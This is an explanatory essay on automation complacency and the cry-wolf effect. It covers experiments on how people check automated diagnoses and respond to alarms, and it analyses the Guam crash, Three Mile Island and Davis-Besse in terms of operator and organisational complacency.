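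Studies that did not rely on clicks have found something similar. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots in a simulator looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. Researchers can therefore use a log of clicks or eye movements to tell that someone failed to check, but not whether a completed check helped.

### What a check is worth

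Counting readings gives Moray and Inagaki the standard they asked for, but the standard treats a full check as ideal whatever it costs. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability p, a check would reveal the mistake with probability q, acting on the mistake would cost L, and the check itself costs k. On average, the check is worth making only if

p × q × L > k

The score from 0 to 1 does not account for k, so a student who skips a reading loses marks even if opening it would not have been worthwhile.

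In the first of the 2012 experiments, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, and a wrong repair order wasted at least the 60 seconds that a repair took. Counting only that minute, even a perfect check would have saved an average of about three seconds per fault. Checking probably took longer than that, because students had to open and interpret at least two readings, and often more. Judged only by time, students who skipped the check therefore probably made the better choice. But the researchers had told them to check, and a wrong repair to a real cabin's oxygen supply could do far more harm than wasting a minute.

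The students seemed to choose sensibly which readings to skip. Manzey and colleagues distinguished readings that were necessary to verify a diagnosis from those that were merely relevant. Over time, students opened fewer of the merely relevant readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers describe this as optimisation, since it saved effort without weakening the check. Bahner and colleagues had counted all relevant readings in their earlier experiment, so some of the 40% that their students left unopened may have mattered little. The rest evidently mattered, since the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened far fewer readings than the others.

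People also checked less when checking was harder. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, which required only two. For the most complex faults, students also had to try adjusting the system to distinguish two possible causes, and they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. Those with the most automated aid were the most likely to omit the adjustments. Either a rational or a complacent monitor might save effort this way. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how likely the aid was to be wrong about complex faults.

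An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, also cited by Manzey and colleagues, suggests that people check more when checking doesn't delay the repair. The task was much the same, but the most automated aid waited for a fixed time and then went ahead unless the operator vetoed it. Accepting the diagnosis quickly therefore didn't speed up the repair, and people with this aid spent more time checking than people with a less automated one. In the 2012 experiment, where accepting sooner did mean a sooner repair, people with the most automated aid decided fastest, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the others. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Manzey and colleagues warn that time pressure and practice make the earlier results hard to interpret.

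Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore a good reason not to call every skipped check complacent. It applies much less to the eleven students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They had already done most of the checking, and a little more attention to what was on the screen would have let them catch the error.

### Training with failures

Telling people that an aid can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner and colleagues trained students in two groups. One group practised with an aid that failed to announce two of the ten faults. The other was told that such failures could happen but did not experience any. When the aid first failed to announce a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them.

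The difference had almost disappeared by the aid's second silent failure, which 22% of one group and 18% of the other missed. The students who had only heard about failures apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the initial gap.

The effect of the training was also narrow. Students who had experienced silent failures looked at more readings while no alarm was sounding, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. In an earlier experiment from the same group, people who had seen the aid give false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at more readings when there was no alarm.

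This is hard to describe as movement along a single scale of trust. A student who has become wary when the aid gives no alert, but still accepts its diagnoses too readily, trusts the machine's functions to different degrees. Lee and See would call this specificity. However, Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust of one function could spread to others. If distrust does stay with the function that failed, training has to include failures of every function that people will need to check.

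The second of the 2012 experiments tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had first reported this experiment in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one at the end.

| Experience before the final wrong diagnosis | Followed it after five correct diagnoses | Followed it after 20 correct diagnoses |
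|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students without an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced one. The researchers had expected people to follow it more often after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but the length of the run made no significant difference. Both error rates are far below the 74% in the 2008 experiment, although the tasks were similar and all the participants were trained engineering students, so there is no standard rate at which people follow wrong advice.

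Students in the longer sessions who met an early failure reported a sharp drop in trust. Their trust rose slowly as the aid went on giving correct diagnoses, and by the end it had roughly made up the loss. They did not become less careful about checking as their trust recovered, even though distrust had presumably started the habit. Over the whole session they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had met no early failure.

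The extra checking did not take significantly longer, which suggests that the early failure made people use their time better. The failure need not have made them reject correct advice, either. In the first 2012 experiment, students opened over 90% of the necessary readings and still chose the right repair nearly every time the aid was right. Checking the evidence before deciding gives people a reason to accept correct diagnoses as well as to reject wrong ones.

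These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. This is partly because practice with an aid that is always right gives people no reason to check it, and partly because training can reduce errors without preventing them all. In the 2012 experiment, seeing the aid fail made errors much rarer, but two students who had seen it fail still followed it when it failed again.

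### Two feedback loops

In their 2010 model, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as changes in attention that develop with experience and depend on the person, the situation and the automation together. Two feedback loops drive these changes.

The positive loop is positive in the engineering sense that each step strengthens the next. An aid gives good advice, the operator's trust grows, and she puts less effort into checking. Since the advice is usually right, skipping a check saves her time and does no apparent harm, so she is more likely to skip the next one. Reichenbach and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness", a term from earlier work on how people drop precautions that seem to make no difference.

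The negative loop begins when the operator discovers that the aid has failed. Her trust falls and she checks more, which makes her more likely to catch the next failure. The researchers expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success, and the trust ratings confirmed this. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong diagnosis.

The evidence is stronger for the negative loop than for the positive one, at least in behaviour. A failure led to more checking and fewer errors. But in the second 2012 experiment, students who met no early failure did not check significantly less during the session, even though their trust rose over the first three blocks. The drop in merely relevant readings in the first experiment fits the positive loop better, but it did not weaken the check. The experiments lasted hours, whereas an operator may use a system for years, so a slow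 decline in checking could easily have gone unnoticed.

The negative loop also depends on the operator finding out about the failure. In the simulation, she could hardly miss it because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. An operator who follows wrong advice and never learns that it was wrong will count it as another success and trust the aid a little more.

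## Alarms: why false alarms and missed faults cause different failures

In the Berlin experiments, the aid could fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by giving none, and practice with one of these failures did little to protect people against the other. Alarms pose a similar but simpler problem. They can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent during a real fault (a miss).

### Compliance and reliance on silence

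The owner of a smoke detector gets up to look for a fire when it sounds, and sleeps without checking the rooms when it is silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, treated these as separate responses. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, in Meyer's sense, is taking no precaution while it is silent. The second can be called reliance on silence, to distinguish it from reliance in general.

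If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner will probably stop getting up for it. But she has no reason to worry when it is silent, because a detector that reacts to toast will surely react to a burning sofa. A detector that reacts only to thick smoke should have the opposite effect. She should leave at once if it sounds, but its silence is poor evidence that nothing is burning.

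On the one-scale view, either unreliable detector should lower her trust, making her less compliant with alarms and less reliant on silence. Meyer's distinction suggests that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance on silence. It also allows for someone who ignores alarms too readily and depends too much on silence. The one-scale view cannot describe that person, because it would have to place their trust both too low and too high.

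Meyer describes the earlier experiment that led to this distinction in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*. Students in a simulated production plant partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were. But they kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment, so people evidently do not always learn to ignore a bad alarm.

### Predictive values

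How readily someone should comply with an alarm depends on its positive predictive value (PPV), which is the probability that there is a fault when the alarm sounds:

PPV = correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms)

How far she should rely on its silence depends on its negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that there is no fault when the alarm is silent:

NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

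Each behaviour should depend on only one of these values because the alarm is never sounding and silent at once. Suppose that failing to act on a fault costs M, that acting needlessly costs F, and that acting in time prevents the damage. Once the alarm has sounded, acting is worthwhile if

PPV × M > (1 − PPV) × F

NPV does not appear here, because it describes only the times when the alarm is silent. During a silence, taking a precaution is worthwhile if

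(1 − NPV) × M > NPV × F

and PPV is irrelevant. If a neglected fault costs 50 times as much as a needless response, an operator should act on any alarm with a PPV above about 2%. It can therefore make sense to comply with an alarm that is nearly always false.

PPV and NPV also depend on how common faults are. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated detector that caught 80% of faulty cases but also went off for 40% of fault-free ones. When 5% of cases were faulty, its PPV was 10% and its NPV 98%. When 81% were faulty, its PPV was 90% and its NPV 41%. A manufacturer who tests an alarm on a batch with many faults will therefore greatly overestimate how often it will be right when it goes off in ordinary use.

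### Discrimination and threshold

Many detectors measure something, such as the density of smoke, and sound an alarm when the reading passes a set level. Signal detection theory describes a detector by its threshold and its discrimination. The threshold is how much evidence of a fault the detector needs before it sounds. Discrimination is how well its readings separate faulty cases from fault-free ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the readings for faulty and fault-free cases form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. An engineer can calculate it from the detector's record:

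d′ = z(share of faulty cases that set off the alarm) − z(share of fault-free cases that set off the alarm)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

The table shows what happens when a detector makes 1,000 checks and 20 of them involve a real fault.

| Detector | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, sensitive threshold | 19 | 1 | about 350 | 5% | 99.8% |
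| d′ = 2, strict threshold | about 10 | about 10 | about 20 | 33% | 98.9% |
| d′ = 3, strict threshold | about 17 | about 3 | about 20 | 45% | 99.6% |

With a d′ of 2, changing from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches about nine more faults but adds about 330 false alarms, or roughly 35 for every extra fault caught. Moving the threshold cannot avoid this trade-off, but raising d′ to 3, perhaps with a better sensor, cuts the misses from about ten to about three without adding any false alarms. The same two measures can describe a person who reviews a machine's work.

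Slightly more than half the alarms from even the best detector in the table are false, because fault-free cases outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. An operator therefore can't conclude from false alarms alone that the engineers built a bad detector.

Designers have good reason to choose a sensitive threshold, since a missed fault usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. But the benefit depends on the operator continuing to respond. Suppose she acts on every alarm from the strict detector with a d′ of 2, but on only a random half of those from the sensitive one. She will deal with about ten faults with either detector, but with the sensitive one she will respond to about 175 false alarms instead of 20.

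### Whether the two behaviours are independent

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance on silence. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge went outside a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 test trials.

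One group had no aid. Each of the others had an aid that sounded a spoken alert when it detected a failure.

| Aid | Alerts in the 40 trials with a failure | Alerts in the 40 trials without one |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 |

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told students in advance which error to expect. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure therefore had no need to look at the gauge until the aid sounded. If they looked anyway, they would probably track the target less well, so the researchers measured tracking in the seconds before any failure or alert.

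The average tracking error was 243 for students whose aid gave false alarms, 182 for those whose aid missed failures, and no more than 131 in either of the other groups. Even in trials where nothing failed and the aid stayed silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked significantly worse than those with the perfect one. False alarms had apparently made them rely less on the aid's silence, although nothing had ever failed when it was silent.

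False alarms also reduced compliance. After a correct alert, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students whose aid missed failures took 0.37 seconds, so the misses did not slow their response to alerts.

The students whose aid gave false alarms still used it. They accepted 93% of its correct alerts but only 35% of its false ones, so they must often have looked at the gauge before answering. Yet they distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students with no aid, with a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03. Students with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, not significantly different from having no aid, and caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed. Watching the gauge during silences made sense for them but was wasted effort for the students with false alarms.

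Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage overall than misses. This is well supported for detecting failures but less so for tracking, where performance with the two imperfect aids did not differ significantly. The groups were also small. Each had eight students, and the miss-prone group had seven after the researchers excluded one for unusually poor tracking.

An earlier experiment suggests the same thing. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew participants' attention towards the raw readings and away from their other tasks, an effect expected only if the alarm often missed faults. However, the experiment had too little statistical power to settle the question.

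False alarms might affect both behaviours because they are more noticeable than misses. Someone who hears an alert and sees a normal gauge knows at once that the aid is wrong, but she may never discover a miss. False alarms may therefore lead her to conclude that the aid is generally bad, without considering which kind of error it makes.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made false alarms and misses about equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. In some blocks, a red signal before the image meant that a 3 was probably present, and a green signal meant that it was probably absent. Students learned after every image whether they had been right, so they could discover a wrong green signal as easily as a wrong red one.

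The researchers measured reliance by how much more evidence students needed to report a 3 after a green signal than with no signal. Green signals were right 90% of the time in both groups the researchers compared. Students relied on them when 95% of red signals were right, but not when only 75% were. Raising the accuracy of green signals from 75% to 95% did not significantly change compliance with red ones. False alarms therefore affected both reliance and compliance, even when misses were just as visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them less willing to depend on an all-clear.

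The students also gave the signals too little weight. In every group, they would have done better by following the signals and ignoring the images.

Other results conflict with this pattern. In a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice, people searched aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms and misses each reduced both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, though false alarms mostly affected compliance and misses mostly affected reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance or that misses reduced compliance. Their students almost always relied on a green light, whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the alarms were right.

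This last result is weaker evidence for independence than it looks. Manzey and colleagues varied how common faults were, so the students who saw the most false alarms also had the most dependable green lights. The green lights' better record could have hidden any distrust that spread to them from the alarms. The researchers say they did not design the experiments to test this.

Compliance and reliance on silence are distinct but not independent. False alarms clearly reduce compliance, and misses clearly reduce reliance on silence. In several experiments, false alarms also reduced reliance on silence, but there is much less evidence that misses reduce compliance.

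### The cry-wolf effect

Frequent false alarms can make people respond slowly to an alarm or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were right, but slowly when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues studied the effect in four experiments with 256 participants working in a simulated chemical plant. In the first experiment, 56 students ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while containers of the finished product passed an inspection point. A red light was the alarm for a faulty container, and a green light meant the container seemed sound. Students could send each container for reworking or let it pass, but could not check it. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them exactly how often the alarm was right.

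By the second half of the test, students whose alarm was right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of alarms. Those whose alarm was right 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all alarms. Of the 35 students whose alarm was right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarm was often a sensible choice. A student whose alarm was right 30% of the time would make the correct decision in 70% of cases by ignoring every alarm. If she responded to a random 30% of alarms, to match their accuracy, she would be right in only 58%:

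0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task, and the students with less accurate alarms did complete more orders.

These students knew how poor their alarm was, so the cry-wolf effect does not always come from distrust in the strict sense. If they had held a higher opinion of the alarm, their beliefs would have been less accurate and their scores lower.

In a real plant, however, ignoring alarms could be disastrous. The experiment penalised a missed fault and a needless response equally, but a missed fault in a reactor might do far more harm. If it were 50 times as harmful, the students should have responded to every alarm, even when only 10% were right. When misses are much more serious and operators cannot check alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend that employers require them to respond every time. Airlines usually do this for collision-avoidance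 warnings. If most alarms are right, they suggest automating the response, since operators would comply with nearly all of them anyway.

### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open a display that always showed whether a container was faulty, but this took about eight seconds and interrupted their work on the orders. The researchers expected students to check mainly when about half of the alarms were right and the outcome was hardest to guess, and to ignore alarms that were right only 10% of the time.

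Instead, students checked most of those alarms too. No student ignored more than 90% of alarms, and among those whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half. The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared, although the alarm was no more accurate than before and students knew just as much about its accuracy. Their low opinion of the alarm now led them to check it instead of dismissing it.

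Students made the right decision after 98% of alarms when only 10% of the alarms were correct, but after only 82% when 70% were correct. With the more accurate alarm, they more often responded without checking. They seemed willing to take a 10% chance of reworking a sound container, but not a 10% chance of letting a faulty one pass, even though both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

Checking took time away from the other task. Students whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 for similar groups in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues describe some of this checking as excessive, since students could safely have skipped many checks when alarms were nearly always false. Such checking would be easier to justify in a real plant, where a missed fault could be much more serious.

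In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked slightly less often, but they still checked most alarms unless 90% of the alarms were right. Only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Adding other work had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, checks were as quick as in the second, but 60 students also had to open and close valves in sequence to replace the plant's coolant. Students whose alarm was right 10% of the time now ignored most alarms, and three of those 12 ignored more than 90%. Those whose alarm was right 70% of the time complied with most alarms without checking. But students whose alarm was right 30% of the time still checked most alarms, so the extra work only partly brought back the cry-wolf effect.

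The extra work also made students rely more on green lights. When 93% of green lights were right, students checked about 40% of them in the second experiment and about 9% in the fourth. Workload therefore increased the risk of both failures, because students ignored more alarms that might have been right and accepted more green lights that might have been wrong. The changes appeared mainly in different groups, but both fit the explanation that students with less time to check went with whichever answer was more likely.

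Suspicion can counter complacency when an operator has time and a quick way to check the alarm, because she can then catch more of its false alarms and missed faults. If she has neither, her suspicion may only make her ignore the alarm.

Real alarms are often harder to deal with than these. The students needed only a few clicks to respond to an alarm, and their checks always revealed the truth. They also faced one alarm at a time, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island faced a flood of them.

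### The suppressed warning at Guam

An organisation can also stop using an alarm, and then its staff cannot respond to it at all. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night, flew into high ground short of the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

The airport's radar had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which was supposed to alert a controller when an aircraft was too low or about to be. The FAA had installed it in 1990 to cover the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar. But from February 1995 the FAA ran it with software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles. That left a ring one nautical mile wide, about 4% of the original area, and none of it was near the airport.

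FAA representatives described the suppression as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alerts, though the agency could not give investigators the specific reasons. FAA inspectors noticed the suppression in 1995 but did not require anyone to correct it. The agency installed new software with the same restriction in 1996, and inspectors did not mention the continued suppression in their 1997 report.

The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that a working warning system would have produced an alert about 64 seconds before impact. That would have given the approach controller time to contact the tower, and the tower time to warn the crew. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. It listed the suppression of the warning system as a contributing factor.

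A separate warning system in the cockpit gave a "minimums" callout about 12 seconds before impact. Investigators calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if the captain had begun to climb then. Six seconds later, the first officer called for him to abandon the approach, but the captain reacted too late.

The FAA's decision was clearly a case of disuse, but whether it came from distrust in the strict sense is harder to tell. The system did produce nuisance alerts, so officials may have been right that most alerts were false. Even so, a low PPV was a poor reason to discard the correct alerts too, when missing one could kill hundreds of people.

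An alert also might not have saved the flight. A controller used to nuisance alerts might have hesitated, much as the controller handling Flight 401 doubted a correct altitude reading. The NTSB thought the alert would probably have got the controller's attention, but the system was suppressed, so he had no alert to respond to.

Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the full system with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alerts a day, and the agency kept working to reduce them.

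## Nuclear power: complacency in control rooms and in plant organisations

The FAA's decision at Guam was an organisational failure, and a controller could not have made up for it by watching his screen more closely. The nuclear industry uses "complacency" for organisations that fail in this way as well as for individual operators. A complacent operator checks her instruments too little, while the industry calls an organisation complacent if the people who run it assume their plant is safe and stop looking for evidence that it is not.

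The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident, uses "complacency" in the organisational sense. Its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) pairs avoiding complacency with encouraging the attitude that "it can happen here". INPO's list of warning flags, which NASA repeated in a presentation on lessons from the nuclear industry, includes overconfidence, when a plant's numbers are good and its staff are "living off past successes".

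Either kind of complacency can occur without the other. A crew may watch its gauges closely even though nobody installed one for the fault that is developing. An organisation can also be just as complacent about a steel pipe as about an automated system.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 in the plant's second reactor, a pressurised water reactor. In this type of reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, regulates the pressure. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens to let some steam out. It should close once the pressure has dropped.

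That morning the valve opened correctly but then stuck open. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. President Carter had appointed the commission, led by John Kemeny, to investigate the accident.

The control panel had a light for this valve, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. How far a reading should change an operator's mind depends on how much likelier it is if the valve has stuck than if it has closed:

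odds of a stuck valve after the reading = odds before × P(reading if stuck) / P(reading if closed)

Once the control system had sent the signal, the light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck. The probability of that reading was 1 in both cases, so it should not have changed an operator's odds that the valve had stuck. In signal detection theory, the light's discrimination (d′) for a stuck valve was zero. Even checking it every ten seconds would not have helped an operator learn whether the valve had stuck.

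Meanwhile, the reactor's emergency pumps started automatically and injected water at high pressure. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. Their training had conditioned them to keep it at a specified level, and they feared that the system was "going solid", or filling up completely. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

The level gauge was probably accurate. A rising level normally means more water in the whole system, but not when there is an opening at the top of the pressurizer. As steam escaped, water rose into the pressurizer while the system as a whole was losing water. For long periods the pumps delivered too little water or none, and much of the reactor's core was no longer under water. The commission estimated that the metal cladding on 90% of the fuel rods failed, though almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel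 stayed inside the plant. It concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell behind and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off their scales, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The engineering firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms, but never solved the problem. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on ordinary days, so a lit alarm was a poor predictor of trouble.

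### Complacency or poor information

The evidence for complacency is that the operators believed the light for over two hours and did not heed other signs. The pressure kept falling after the emergency pumps came on, while the temperature of the cooling water stayed constant, and together these readings indicated a leak. The operators' mistake resembles an omission error, because they did nothing about the leak when the light did not indicate one.

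There is more evidence that poor information misled the operators. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed a second valve, the block valve. The operators were watching the water level closely, but their training had not prepared them for the level to rise while the reactor was losing water.

Another crew had already made much the same mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The water level in the pressurizer rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The event had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

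In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan defends the Three Mile Island crew. He was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, so he is hardly neutral. But the crews at the two plants misread the same combination of readings in the same way. Similar training and displays explain this better than two separate lapses in watchfulness.

Complacency also does not explain why the Three Mile Island operators cut back the emergency pumps. They overrode automation that was right, which is under-reliance. They do not seem to have distrusted the pumps, but cut the flow because they thought the system had too much water. On the same morning, they relied too much on an indicator light and too little on an automatic safety system. A general suspicion of automation might have led them to doubt the light, but it would also have given them another reason to override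 the pumps.

### A belief in plant safety

The Kemeny Commission also examined the companies and regulators outside the control room, and witnesses repeatedly used the word "mindset". Nuclear plants had operated for many years with no evidence of harm to the public, and the commission found that the belief in their safety "grew into a conviction".

This conviction affected which accidents people studied. Engineers and regulators had carefully analysed the sudden break of a huge pipe, which requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it. They paid much less attention to small leaks, which can develop slowly and may require operators to control them. Yet a government study in 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American plants had run for more than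 400 reactor-years, and the commission concluded from the study that the industry should have expected such an accident within that period.

A clean record is weak evidence against a risk of this size. Suppose that the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 400 for each year that a reactor runs. The chance of completing 400 reactor-years without one is then

(1 − 1/400)^400 ≈ 0.37

An industry with this level of risk would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of a spotless record, which its managers could easily mistake for proof that their plants were safe.

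The industry had also received warnings about the mistake the operators later made. After the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns more than a year before the accident. Nobody passed the warnings on to the companies that ran the plants.

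These warnings predate the accident, so they are better evidence of organisational complacency than the accident itself. They should still be interpreted with some caution, because the investigators knew which warnings had turned out to matter, while people at the time had to pick them out from all the others.

Their assumptions about operators also made regulators less likely to ask how a crew would respond to a misleading display. The Kemeny Commission criticised a persistent belief that designers could make plants "people-proof". An NRC director testified that his colleagues had seen the operator as "a force for good", so they thought leaving operators out of their analyses was cautious. They had not considered that an operator might switch off equipment that was protecting the reactor.

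The commission wanted the industry to treat nuclear power as potentially dangerous by its nature, and to keep asking whether its safeguards were sufficient.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. About six and a half inches of steel should have held it in place. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes the cavity they found beside it, which covered 20 to 30 square inches and went right through the lid's carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed for the task, had been holding back the reactor's full pressure there.

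The cooling water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through a crack in the nozzle, and the acid had eaten away the steel. If the lining had failed too, the reactor would have started losing cooling water.

There had been signs of a leak for years. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), boric acid had clogged filters, collected on the fins of air coolers and built up in large amounts on the lid. Staff photographed the deposits on the lid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. The task force found that the NRC's senior inspector at the plant also knew about them that spring, but did not tell his supervisor or investigate.

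People had an innocent explanation for the deposits. In reactors of this make, water could leak onto the lid from flanges above it, and engineers expected the boric acid to dry into crystals that would do little damage. They therefore treated the deposits much as operators treat an alarm that often sounds for harmless reasons. But at least twice before at Davis-Besse, leaking acid had corroded steel parts much more than engineers had assumed.

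In 1993, the NRC and the industry judged that a leaking nozzle was unlikely to badly damage a reactor's lid, because they expected routine inspections to find the leak first. However, tests indicated that a boric acid solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year. Some people at the NRC knew about these tests, but the results were not widely known there. At that rate, the acid could get through the 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months. It is often hard to say how frequently an ideal monitor would check, but the plant's refuelling shutdowns in 2000 and 2002 were 22 months apart, so even a careful inspection at every shutdown could have come too late.

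By 2001, several similar plants had found cracked nozzles, and the NRC asked the plants at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC prepared an order to stop the plant running after December, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

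The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the wider industry had failed to follow up on what they knew. At the plant, it found that staff had long accepted degraded equipment and that managers lacked a questioning attitude. These findings fit organisational complacency well. The task force also found that the plant had treated the symptoms of problems to minimise disruption to production, which also points to a commercial motive.

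Some employees were also dishonest. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while arguing that Davis-Besse was safe to keep running. Prosecutors later convicted two employees of concealing a material fact and making false statements, while a third was acquitted. People who conceal a plant's condition may be worried about it, so complacency does not explain everything that went wrong at Davis-Besse. Reminding employees to stay alert would also do little to stop them from hiding problems they had already noticed.

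### The questioning attitude

The NRC concluded that a weak safety culture was among the root causes at Davis-Besse. Its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists nine traits of a positive safety culture. One is a questioning attitude, in which people "avoid complacency and continually challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to a mistake.

The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014), which came out of four public workshops with the industry, divides this trait into four attributes:

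- People recognise that nuclear technology is special and that complex technologies can fail in unpredictable ways.
- They stop when conditions are uncertain, and assess the risks before going on.
- They challenge assumptions and speak up when they think something is wrong.
- They avoid complacency by planning for mistakes, hidden problems and inherent risk, "even while expecting successful outcomes".

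The NRC illustrates the last attribute with observable behaviour. Before authorising work, people confirm that they have met a procedure's prerequisites rather than assuming this from the general state of the plant. Workers also review the site every time they do a job, however often the job has gone well before.

None of this requires people to distrust their equipment. An engineer can correctly believe a pump will start 99 times out of 100 and still prepare for the time it does not.

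Distrust can even work against a questioning attitude. Another of the NRC's examples is that workers should investigate an abnormal reading before they continue, and should not automatically blame the instrument. Someone who generally distrusts instruments can easily dismiss a reading that does not fit. At Three Mile Island, the rising water level and the falling pressure seemed to contradict each other, but an open valve at the top of the pressurizer explained both. A distrustful operator might have decided that one of the gauges was broken, while a questioning operator would have looked for a fault that could explain both readings.

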